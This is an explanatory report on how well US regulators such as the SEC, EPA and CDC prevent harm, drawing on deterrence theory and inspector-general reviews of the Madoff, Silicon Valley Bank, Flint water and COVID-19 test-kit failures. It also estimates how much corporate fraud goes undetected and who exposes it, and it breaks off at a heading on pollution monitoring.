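# Do regulatory agencies prevent the harms they target? Evidence from financial, environmental and public-health oversight, and what it implies for AI auditing

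## What the agencies are meant to prevent and how prevention is measured

Legislatures charge regulatory agencies with preventing particular kinds of harm. The agencies can usually write detailed rules, check whether people obey them and penalise those who do not. Four of the best known in the United States deal with securities fraud, pollution, unsafe food and medicines, and disease. Economists, lawyers and official investigators have tried to estimate how much harm these agencies prevent, and they often disagree. The question now matters for AI too, because governments are setting up bodies to audit the companies that build advanced systems.

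### The four agencies and their powers

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. The SEC summarizes the purpose of its founding laws as making companies that sell securities to the public tell the truth about their business and its risks, and making brokers, dealers and exchanges treat investors fairly. According to an investor bulletin updated in 2021, the SEC writes rules, reviews company disclosures, examines brokers and investment advisers, and brings civil charges. The Department of Justice handles criminal cases. Other organizations do much of the routine checking. FINRA, a self-regulatory body, oversees brokers, and private accounting firms audit companies' books and are paid by the companies they audit. A separate board, under SEC oversight, supervises the auditors.

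The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates from 1970, early in what the Cato Institute describes as a major wave of health and safety regulation. It targets pollution of air, water and land by limiting what plants may release, requiring many of them to report their own discharges, inspecting them, and pursuing violators through administrative penalties and the courts. State agencies do a large share of the inspecting and penalising.

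The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guards against unsafe or ineffective medicines, contaminated food and faulty medical devices. A company needs FDA approval before selling a new drug or vaccine, so the agency can stop a dangerous product before patients take it. Manufacturers must then meet production standards. Congress writes the laws behind those standards and sets the FDA's budget, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's guide to vaccine governance. States license the doctors who prescribe approved products and the pharmacists who dispense them.

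The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mostly monitors and advises. Sekar (2024), in the Congressional Research Service report *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, calls it "not primarily a regulatory agency". It funds and assists state and local health departments, tracks disease and publishes guidelines that are generally not binding. Its few regulatory powers cover quarantine, imports of animals and infectious material, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and some matters of occupational health. It depends on the states even to learn of outbreaks. State laws require doctors and laboratories to report cases to health departments, which pass the data on to the CDC.

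Neither the CDC nor the FDA can impose a national vaccine mandate outside a declared emergency, according to KFF's *How HHS, FDA, and CDC Can Influence U.S. Vaccine Policy*. CDC advice can still gain legal force through state laws, which often tie a pharmacist's authority to give a vaccine to the recommendations of the CDC's immunisation committee, as ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* documents. Most of the CDC's work is therefore better judged by whether its warnings come in time and whether states, doctors and patients act on them than by how many violations it deters.

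### From a rule to less harm

Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, describe regulation as a chain in which policymakers adopt a policy, agencies implement it, firms change their behaviour, and the environment or public health improves as a result. Implementation includes monitoring, detecting violations, and sanctioning or correcting them, and the chain can break at any step.

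The rule itself may ask for too little. In the 1990s, 14 states made factories that used toxic chemicals write plans for using less of them. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, note that planning laws of this type sometimes do not oblige a firm to carry out its plan. (They may work anyway. Coglianese and Bennear cite a comparison of states with and without the laws that linked them to a fall of roughly 30 percent in toxic releases.)

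Monitoring can easily fail when agencies rely on firms to report on themselves. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the EPA, describes a study of hazardous waste in which pollution violations fell as states spent more on the environment, while record-keeping violations rose. The plants may have become cleaner, or some may have just stopped reporting. Inspectors can also miss violations when they visit, because a firm that breaks the law on purpose will try to hide it.

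Sanctions can be too weak to change firms' behavior. Shimshack reports that notices of violation without a fine did little to improve compliance among pulp and paper mills. Firms can also stop responding to a tool that once worked. Inspections by the federal workplace safety agency reduced injuries by about 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and 1 percent in 1992–98. Regulated firms can also clean up without much benefit to the public if production moves elsewhere. *Looking backward to move regulations forward* (Cropper, Fraas and Morgenstern, 2017) raises this concern about costly rules that cover some plants in an industry and exempt others.

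### When a firm has reason to comply

The standard account of why anyone obeys a rule comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 essay reappeared as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. A person offends, in this account, when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the condition is short. Let G be the gain from violating, p the probability of detection and punishment, and F the penalty. The firm keeps G either way and pays F only if someone catches it, so it expects to make G − pF. It complies when

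p × F > G.

Suppose a violation brings in $10 million and the chance of detection is one in three. A $10 million fine would leave the firm with an expected profit of about $6.7 million. The firm loses money on average only if the total penalty exceeds $30 million. That total includes any money the firm has to hand back, so if a court recovers the $10 million gain, the additional fine must exceed $20 million. The total must exceed $100 million if the chance of detection is one in ten, and $1 billion if it is one in a hundred.

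Becker showed that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders would be to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines on those caught, because inspectors cost money and fines cost society little. A company cannot pay more than it owns, which limits how far larger fines can replace inspections. Shimshack cites a study of 2,000 chemical facilities in which subsidiaries had higher toxic release rates than other plants, and suggests that liability rules, by protecting parent companies, may weaken the incentive to cut pollution. In Becker's model, the common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity holds only if offenders like risk.

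Managers do not seem to make the calculation precisely. In a survey of 233 firms that Shimshack describes, 89 percent of respondents could recall some penalty against another company, but they often could not recall details such as the size of the fine. Sixty-three percent had taken some environmental action after hearing of a penalty. The researchers concluded that such news works more as a reminder, or as reassurance that competitors must obey too, than as a source of fear. Becker's condition is still useful for spotting penalties that are plainly too small, but it predicts less well how a firm will respond to a slightly larger penalty.

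Enforcement can deter in two ways. Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the later conduct of the firm that received it, and general deterrence is the effect on other firms that might receive one. An early study of 77 American pulp and paper mills found specific deterrence: in the quarter after an inspection, discharges of oxygen-depleting waste fell by as much as 20 percent. A later study of 217 mills found that one additional fine cut the statewide rate of water pollution violations by about two-thirds in the following year, and that nearly all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined. By the second year the effect had shrunk to about 27 percent. Shimshack, who co-wrote the later study, cautions that results in this field can depend on the statistical method. If general deterrence is anywhere near this strong, a study that compares inspected plants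 with their neighbours will understate the effect of inspections, because the neighbours' conduct will have improved too.

### Why prevention is hard to measure

Regulatory failures are easier to see than successes. Bernard Madoff's fraud, which the SEC missed for years, had thousands of identifiable victims, but nobody can identify the investors who escaped fraud because regulation deterred it. The public judges regulators by what it can see. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a book chapter summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, argue that after a disaster critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first, and that the reforms they then demand are not always needed.

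An evaluator wants to know what would have happened without the agency, rule or inspection. Coglianese and Bennear describe the ideal experiment as time travel. A researcher would observe a plant under the policy, then go back and observe the same period again with only the policy removed. In practice, researchers can observe each period only once, and the obvious substitutes for this experiment are misleading.

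One substitute is to compare inspected firms with uninspected ones, but agencies send inspectors where they expect trouble. Suppose the plants an agency inspects would have had eight violations a year each without inspection, that inspection cuts this to six, and that the plants it doesn't inspect have two each. Inspection has prevented a quarter of the violations at the inspected plants. Those plants still have three times as many violations as the others, which could be misread as evidence that inspection does nothing or makes things worse. Shimshack warns that this reverse causation tends to hide true deterrence, which is why many studies relate a plant's conduct to inspections in an earlier period.

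It is hard to tell from the number of enforcement actions whether an agency is preventing harm. A rise in fines may mean that firms are breaking the law more or that the agency is trying harder, and a fall may mean that the agency has succeeded or given up. Comparing conduct before and after a rule can also mislead, because firms often act early. Cropper and colleagues point out that paper mills had cut their dioxin and chloroform emissions sharply before the EPA issued its final rule on them in 1998. A comparison that starts on the date of the rule misses those cuts, while one that starts earlier may credit the rule with changes caused by state or voluntary programmes.

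A better comparison uses firms that the rule left out for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Suppose emissions per plant fall from 100 tonnes to 70 in a state with a new law, and from 80 to 65 across the border. The 15-tonne fall across the border is an estimate of how much emissions would have fallen without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the other 15 of the 30 tonnes. This method, called difference-in-differences, is accurate only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers have to argue for that assumption because data can't prove it.

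The evidence on the four agencies comes in several kinds, each with its own limits. Official inquiries can establish who knew what and where oversight failed, but they usually follow disasters and so cannot show how often oversight works. Estimates of undetected violations measure how much agencies miss, but not how many more violations there would be if nobody were checking. Natural experiments, like the two-state comparison above, measure an effect, but only for the firms and years they cover. Randomised trials assign firms by chance to be inspected or not, or to be inspected under different rules, which removes most doubt about cause. Such trials are rare, and they usually test a change in how an agency works, since no one removes an agency at random. Tests for regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that turns regulation to the industry's own benefit, may explain why an agency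 is lax, but they seldom measure the resulting harm.

### Less harm, enough less, and the rare disaster

People who argue about whether an agency works are often answering different questions, such as whether a rule reduced harm and whether it reduced harm enough. The EPA's 1998 rule for pulp and paper mills clearly reduced harm. The studies that Cropper and colleagues review compared these mills with mills outside the rule and found that chloroform emissions fell by close to the 99 percent that the EPA had predicted, counting some cuts made before the rule. Toxic air pollutants fell by only about half the predicted amount, and fine particles did not fall substantially. Whether the rule reduced harm enough depends on the standard, and the EPA's forecast is a doubtful standard because the agency had not fully allowed for mills that were already cleaning up.

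An agency may prevent enough harm without stopping every violation. Carrigan and Harrington distinguish absolute deterrence, which aims to stop every violation, from optimal deterrence, which aims to stop only those that do more harm than good. *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* (2020) adds economists' usual warning that intervening in a market that already works well is likely to lose more than it gains. An agency can therefore reduce harm and still do too little or too much.

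*Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) uses the term regulatory disaster for a catastrophe that comes at least partly from failures or unforeseen effects of the system meant to prevent it. A good record on everyday violations offers limited reassurance about rare disasters of this kind, since the rules may have been designed for everyday conditions. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a congressional inquiry found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe storms. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) uses this example to show how policy overlooks extreme events.

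Statistics are little help in judging whether an agency prevents rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and an agency halves that risk. The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is about 67 percent without the agency and 82 percent with it. Neither 20 quiet years nor a single disaster would be strong evidence of whether the agency works. Some regulators therefore act without waiting for such evidence. Carrigan and Harrington describe precautionary rules, which restrict an activity or build in a margin of safety while the science is still uncertain, as a way to guard against unlikely but very damaging events.

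## What official inquiries found after major failures

After a regulatory disaster, someone in government usually investigates what the agency knew and did. For US federal agencies, this is often an inspector general, who works inside the agency but investigates it independently and can read its e-mails and question its staff. Inspectors general examined the SEC's handling of Bernard Madoff, the EPA's response to lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, and the CDC's first COVID-19 test kits. The Federal Reserve, which had been Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work after the bank collapsed in 2023. In most of these cases, officials had received warnings long before the public learned of the harm.

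### Bernard Madoff, 1992–2008

Madoff ran a well-known trading firm in New York and, alongside it, an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme. He paid existing clients with money from new ones instead of investing it. The scheme ended only when he confessed in December 2008. Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, told the Senate what his office had learned from about 3.7 million e-mails and 122 witnesses (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

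The SEC received six substantive complaints over 16 years. The one in 1992 concerned a firm that promised "100%" safe investments with high, steady returns. SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme and discovered that the firm placed all its clients' money with Madoff. They made sure those clients got their money back, but they seem not to have considered that Madoff might have taken it from other clients. They looked at records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds securities centrally for Wall Street firms and so can confirm whether a trade took place, but they got these records from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that asking DTC directly would have exposed the fraud that year.

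The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who sent the SEC versions of it in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last version called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff's returns were too steady and that he claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options. A hedge fund manager raised similar doubts in May 2003. In April 2004 SEC examiners came across e-mails at another firm whose employees had worked out from public information that Madoff could not be trading options as he said. The exchanges did not handle enough options, and nobody could plausibly have taken the other side of such large private trades. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote to the SEC in October 2005. A "concerned citizen" wrote in December 2006 and again in March 2008, the second time saying that Madoff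 kept two sets of records.

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one team that he had already given the other the information it wanted. Both teams looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders, and made little effort to check whether the trades existed. One team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the forerunner of FINRA, for trading data, but never sent it because the data would have taken too long to review. In the other examination, an assistant director wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear trades. The institution replied that the account had no activity in the period in question. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

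Markopolos's 2005 complaint led to an enforcement investigation with similar failings. The staff were fairly inexperienced and spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. When they asked the NASD whether Madoff had held options on a particular date, it said he had held none, and the staff did not follow up. In May 2006 Madoff gave them his DTC account number under oath. He later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" that nobody checked, according to Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009).

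Kotz found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff affected the staff's work or that senior officials interfered, so regulatory capture in its crudest form does not explain the failure. He did find that the examinations made things worse, because Madoff reassured some hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had looked at his business. The inspections therefore helped the fraud to grow, an effect that the standard theory of deterrence omits by treating a failed inspection as merely wasted.

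### Silicon Valley Bank, 2018–2023

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology companies and their investors, mostly in accounts far above the federal insurance limit. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the bank put much of this money into long-term securities while interest rates were low. Such securities lose value when rates rise, and a bank that has to sell them to repay depositors takes the loss. Uninsured depositors who expect this have good reason to withdraw their money before others do. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew over $40 billion. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, but California's regulator closed it that morning.

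In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors had identified many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) but were slow to act on them. In 2018, after Congress loosened the law, the Federal Reserve had raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors rated its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash when depositors want it, as "strong" throughout. Their checks were light, with one examiner typically covering liquidity, interest rates and the investment portfolio.

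A larger and more experienced team took over in 2021 and found basic weaknesses in its first examination. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* lists six formal findings that the team sent SVB that November. One finding was that the bank's stress tests, which estimate how much cash it would need if depositors left, relied on comparisons with banks unlike SVB. In May 2022 the team told SVB that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate. In August it lowered the bank's management rating, but in the letter announcing this it still described the cash buffer as sufficient.

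By then SVB was failing its improved stress tests. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need over 30 days. A month later it was about $23 billion short over 90 days. Supervisors and managers both described the 30-day gap as an "operational" shortfall. The reviewers thought SVB appeared to be breaking a binding rule and that supervisors should have ordered it to raise cash immediately. In October the bank changed some assumptions in its tests, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to assess it in 2023.

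Examiners were just as slow on interest rates. They noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but made no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a meeting in January 2023 at which officials discussed the downgrade and raised no concerns about it. The bank failed before the downgrade was final.

Staff told the reviewers that they had waited and kept gathering evidence because they felt pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required this. The new team was also reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating that was only months old, and SVB's good profits seemed to make up for its poor controls. The Federal Reserve also lists the 31 findings that were still open when the bank failed. Six were about liquidity and one was about interest rates,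 while at least a dozen dealt with computer systems and data security. A manager could therefore have resolved many of the findings without addressing the liquidity and interest-rate risks that destroyed the bank.

### Flint's drinking water, 2014–2016

In April 2014, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River to save money. Detroit's water contained an additive that coated the inside of pipes. Flint didn't use one, so its water corroded the pipes and picked up lead, which can harm children's development at any dose.

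Michigan and the EPA shared responsibility for preventing lead contamination of Flint's drinking water. Nearly every state enforces the federal drinking water rules itself, while the EPA oversees the states and can step in if they fail. Michigan's environmental department misread the rule on lead. The rule required a city that changed its water source to continue corrosion treatment without a break, but the department told Flint to run two six-month rounds of tests to find out whether it needed treatment.

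The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) describes what happened next. The EPA's regional office learned of the switch in May 2014. In February 2015 a resident reported lead in her tap water at 104 parts per billion (ppb). Under the rule, a city must take further steps if more than 10 percent of sampled homes exceed 15 ppb. An EPA scientist asked what corrosion treatment Flint was using, and on February 27 a state manager replied that the city had an optimised programme, which was false. In March a second sample from the same home reached 397 ppb. The state admitted on April 24 that Flint had no corrosion treatment, and the scientist told the state the next day that the city should never have stopped treating the water for corrosion.

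The EPA and the state then spent months arguing about what the rule meant. By late June the regional office knew of at least four homes above 15 ppb, and its scientist had written a report warning of serious health risks. The regional administrator later said that nobody had conveyed how grave the problem was. In July the region agreed to get a legal opinion from headquarters but did not formally ask for one until September 30. Headquarters responded in November with a general memo on large water systems.

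People outside government had made the danger public months before the EPA issued an emergency order on January 21, 2016. A research team reported in early September 2015 that 40 percent of Flint homes had elevated lead levels, and a local doctor found that the number of children with elevated lead in their blood had risen by 90 percent since the city stopped using Detroit's water. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October.

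The EPA could have issued its emergency order over Flint's water seven months earlier, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016). Regional officials believed that they could not issue one while the state was taking action of its own. Under EPA guidance from 1991, however, the agency should go ahead if the state's action was too weak or too slow. The region could also have ordered corrosion treatment directly, gone to court or put conditions on Michigan's federal grant, but it did none of these. It wanted to preserve its partnership with the state. For years it had let Michigan save money by suspending some of its duties, such as penalising water systems that reported test results late. A contractor advised against this in 2010, but the number of suspended duties rose from 10 to 11 by 2015.

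An order in June 2015 would have shortened residents' exposure to lead, though it might not have ended the exposure quickly because the pipes were already damaged. Lead levels stayed too high until late 2016, a year after Flint returned to Detroit's water.

### The CDC's first COVID-19 tests, 2020

In early 2020 the CDC acted more as a manufacturer than as an overseer. It has traditionally developed the first tests for new diseases and sent them to state and local public health laboratories. Until those laboratories could confirm that its COVID-19 test worked, only the CDC's laboratory could test patients in the United States.

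China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the inspector general of the CDC's parent department, HHS, describes how work on the test kit fell to a research laboratory of two or three scientists. The laboratory had no procedures for manufacturing tests. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people on January 15 and eventually got about 13, some of them part-time. The lead scientist both managed and worked on every stage, which left little room for independent checks.

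A second CDC laboratory made the chemicals for the test kits. The scientists also needed copies of viral genetic material to check that the test could detect the virus. Outside suppliers could not deliver any for at least two weeks, so the second laboratory made both. It would normally keep these jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the chemicals can make a clean sample look infected. The CDC was also using about four different versions of its quality control procedures, and staff could not tell which was current. The CDC sent out kits before it had finished checking them. Within days some laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work properly, and corrected kits did not reach them until the end of February.

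The CDC's internal review, which it updated that October but did not publish, concluded that poor document control and the wrong quality checks had let the fault through, but did not establish what the fault was. In December 2021, CDC scientists reported that contamination during manufacturing had caused false positives and that a flaw in the test's design might also have caused them.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone knew of the problem before the test kits went out. The HHS Inspector General's office, citing the internal review, wrote that staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. But according to a National Public Radio story based on the same review, as summarised by the trade publication G2 Intelligence, a CDC scientist found a high failure rate on February 6, when the kits were boxed and ready, and the agency sent them anyway. It is also unclear how much blame the small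 laboratory deserves. BuzzFeed News obtained documents from the first investigation and questioned its criticism of the laboratory, which Congress, several administrations and the CDC's leaders had neglected for decades. The Inspector General's office found that managers had provided almost no oversight of the test's development. The managers said they had trusted the scientists because most managers were not scientists themselves.

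### Were the agencies short of information?

A lack of information, often cited as a reason to require more reporting from industry and give regulators more power to demand it, explains only parts of these cases. The EPA's regional office was misinformed for eight weeks in early 2015, between the state's false assurance and its admission. The CDC may not have known that its kits were faulty, but it could have found out by finishing its own checks. The Federal Reserve had the results of SVB's failed stress tests for months. The SEC had no proof that Madoff was a fraud, but two outside bodies had given it answers that contradicted his story, and it never asked DTC.

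A larger problem was that information often did not reach the officials who could act on it, or did not persuade them to act. An assistant director at the SEC kept a crucial reply from the examiners. The EPA scientist who understood the danger in Flint could not issue an order, and the regional administrator, who could, did not understand how serious it was. Divided responsibility made this worse. Two SEC offices handled the same case, SVB moved from one supervisory team to another while it was growing fastest, and in Flint each government could wait for the other to act.

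The agencies also had the legal powers to act. The EPA had several that it did not use, and the Federal Reserve could have ordered SVB to raise cash. But officials needed a strong case to act and did not have to justify waiting. SVB's supervisors kept collecting evidence, the EPA's regional office sought a legal opinion, and SEC examiners dropped a request for data because it would be a lot of work. Pushing regulators to move faster also has risks. The CDC's staff skipped steps because they were under intense pressure to hurry.

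A fixed rule might have helped in all four cases by taking the decision away from people who were busy, unsure or under pressure. Kotz was considering a requirement that SEC examiners verify a sample of trades with an outside body whenever someone alleges fraud. The EPA's Inspector General asked for a clear policy on when the agency would override a state. A bank that fails its own liquidity test could face an automatic order to raise cash, and a laboratory could refuse to ship anything that had not passed its final check. None of these inquiries tested such rules, so the case for them rests on reasoning from a few failures.

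### Selection on failure and hindsight

Each of these inquiries exists because something went badly wrong. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, and it makes causes hard to identify. Kotz found that inexperienced staff had examined Madoff. This would help explain the failure if experienced teams usually catch frauds that inexperienced ones miss, but the SEC may also have sent inexperienced staff on many examinations that went well. Studying one failure isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Poor communication between offices is hard to identify as a cause for the same reason, since it is also common in large organisations that do their jobs tolerably well.

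Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it, matters in these inquiries. Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 firms, 10 of which are frauds. Nine of the frauds attract a detailed complaint, but so do 2 percent of the honest firms, because rivals and disappointed customers complain too. An investigator who looks back at the frauds will find an ignored complaint in nine of the 10 cases, which looks damning. But an official who opens complaints as they arrive sees about 209, of which only nine, or about 4 percent, concern a fraud.

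The EPA's regional office had received 87 complaints about Flint's water by January 2016 and mostly answered with form letters. In their defence, staff said that people often complain about the colour or smell of water, especially in poorer cities, and that such complaints have little or no correlation with lead. The Inspector General's office replied that the number of complaints should have alerted them. Both may be right, but a figure in the Inspector General's own report supports the staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found that at least 10 percent of the roughly 68,000 water systems under the lead rule, or at least 6,800, had an open violation. Hardly any of those systems went on to have a crisis like Flint's.

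How far this excuses an official depends on what it would have cost to check. The SEC could have cheaply written to DTC about each of 209 suspicious firms. Ordering a sound bank to raise billions of dollars by mistake would cost far more, and might even start the run the order was meant to prevent. Hindsight is therefore a better defence for SVB's supervisors than for Madoff's examiners. The reviewers wrote that supervisors had been too slow "in hindsight", and that SVB's depositors had left faster than any precedent suggested.

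To guard against hindsight, we can look for people who drew the right conclusion at the time, and there were several. Private firms that looked into Madoff, with no power to demand documents, declined to invest because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. Many other professionals did invest with him, so the signs were not obvious to everyone. The EPA's enforcement office at headquarters recommended an emergency order for Flint as soon as the region briefed it, in September 2015. Weeks before the kits failed, the CDC's lead scientist asked for more staff.

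The people who write an inquiry may also have an interest in its conclusions. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts much of the SVB review but objects that the Federal Reserve blamed the 2018 loosening of bank regulation rather than inflation and its own interest rate rises. The Fed does concede in the review that stricter requirements might not have prevented the bank's failure. Kotz had firmer grounds for claiming that a proper check would have caught Madoff, because his office itself requested the trading records from DTC and other bodies and hired outside experts to repeat parts of the SEC's examinations.

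Inquiries also do not count the disasters that an agency prevented. Kotz's findings about the SEC's failure to catch Madoff would be the same even if the agency had stopped a hundred other Ponzi schemes during that time.

Inquiries are nevertheless the best evidence on how oversight fails. Investigators can find a letter that an examiner drafted but never sent, or learn that a regional office misunderstood its own powers, and no statistical study would detect either. A single well-documented case can also disprove a general claim, such as that regulators will act once they have the facts. Statistics can be badly wrong about these cases. Before December 2008, a researcher with a complete database of SEC examinations would have seen that the agency had examined Madoff three times without finding fraud, and would have had good reason to classify his firm as honest.

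## How much wrongdoing escapes detection and enforcement

Any list of known offenders leaves out those who have not been caught, like Madoff before 2008. To estimate how many are missing, researchers need information from outside the agency's ordinary checks. For corporate fraud, they have used a scandal that suddenly brought closer scrutiny to one group of companies, and for air pollution, satellites that measure the air whether or not the regulator's instruments are running.

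### Estimating undetected fraud

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, audited about a fifth of large public companies, including the energy company Enron. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged that the SEC was looking into its partnerships, and the scandal that followed destroyed both firms. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who did not want to be the next to miss a fraud. Journalists, investment firms and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar fraud.

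Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment, comparing 353 of its former clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Managers who started those frauds could not have known that extra scrutiny was coming, so it cannot have deterred them.

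The calculation needs two assumptions. One is that fraud was equally common in both groups. The other is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, so that the rate of exposed fraud there equals the true rate. Suppose 6 percent of those clients turn out to be fraudulent, but only 2 percent of the other companies do. The others must then be hiding a further 4 percent, and the normal detection rate is 2 ÷ 6, or one third. In general,

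detection rate = exposed fraud rate at other companies ÷ exposed fraud rate at former Andersen clients.

The estimated detection rate varied with the definition of fraud. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors helped to expose, 0.34 for restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts for more than a clerical error, 0.47 for all securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits, and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting. Dyck and his co-authors trusted the two lowest figures most, because new auditors are good at finding accounting problems but would probably not notice other wrongdoing, such as price fixing by a client. Combining those two measures gave a pooled rate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

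They then needed the rate of known fraud in normal conditions. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If those companies were about a third of all the offenders, the total is

3.39% ÷ 0.332 = 10.2%.

By one estimate, about one in ten large public companies was committing securities fraud in any given year (confidence interval 7 to 14 percent), and two out of three frauds were never detected.

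"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. Companies nearly always settle these lawsuits before a verdict, partly because their executives' insurance does not pay if a court convicts them, so the researchers could not establish intent. They describe the 10 percent as companies whose misconduct could lead to a settlement of at least $3 million. Using the same method, the researchers estimate that 41 percent of companies in an average year published accounts with errors that were more than clerical, though many of these errors may have been minor.

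The 10 percent estimate is a lower bound because it rests on the assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which it almost certainly did not. If scrutiny exposed 80 percent of those frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 0.27 instead of 0.33, and about 13 percent of companies would have been committing fraud. Scrutiny also rose at other companies after Enron. This made the two groups look more alike than they would have in normal times, so the estimate leaves out some undetected fraud for that reason too.

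The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, fraud came to light at similar rates in both groups. But auditors helped to expose only 21 frauds in the whole sample, and leaving out communications and transport companies doubles the detection rate based on those frauds from 0.29 to 0.59. The rate based on the 168 restatements hardly changes. Nervous new auditors may also have insisted on corrections that a reasonable auditor would have let pass, and the method would count these as misconduct that normally goes undetected.

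The 10 percent figure also combines a count of all securities frauds with a detection rate for accounting misconduct. Using the detection rate for shareholder lawsuits, 0.47, lowers it to 7.2 percent, which is still twice the rate of known fraud. Other methods mostly give higher numbers. A survey of 169 chief financial officers suggested that 18 percent of companies manipulate their earnings to misrepresent their performance, and a statistical model of suspicious accounts also gave 18 percent. One study concluded that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6 percent of the manipulation is discovered. Much of this variation is probably due to researchers counting different things.

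All of this evidence is old. Congress tightened the rules on auditing and company accounts in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the Andersen study cannot show whether fraud fell afterwards. It does show that a small drop would have been enough to cover what companies spent on complying. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost shareholders 1.6 percent of the value of the stock market each year, or $254 billion in 2004. Cutting the share of fraudulent companies from 10 to 9 percent would have saved about $25 billion a year, and companies spent roughly $20 billion on complying. The researchers reached their often-quoted figure of $830 billion for 2021 by applying the old fraud rate to a larger stock market.

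### Who exposes corporate fraud

The SEC seldom uncovers the frauds that come to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower.

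The SEC exposed 7 percent of the frauds and auditors 10 percent. Employees exposed 17 percent, and journalists and regulators outside finance 13 percent each. Shareholders and the law firms that sue on their behalf found about 3 percent each. The paper attributes the pattern to how hard it is for each group to get information. An employee may learn of a fraud just by doing their job, while an SEC lawyer has to search thousands of companies for it.

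Money seems to make employees more willing to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. These frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of healthcare frauds but only 14 percent of frauds in other industries. Employees also have good reason to keep quiet. Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

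The SEC's 7 percent share understates what the agency contributes. The study covers only frauds that became public, so it misses any that the SEC deterred, and tips are more useful when an agency can act on them. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent and the auditors' share from 6 to 24 percent. The auditors' fourfold increase suggests that they had been missing, or keeping quiet about, many frauds they could have detected.

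### Pollution when nobody is measuring

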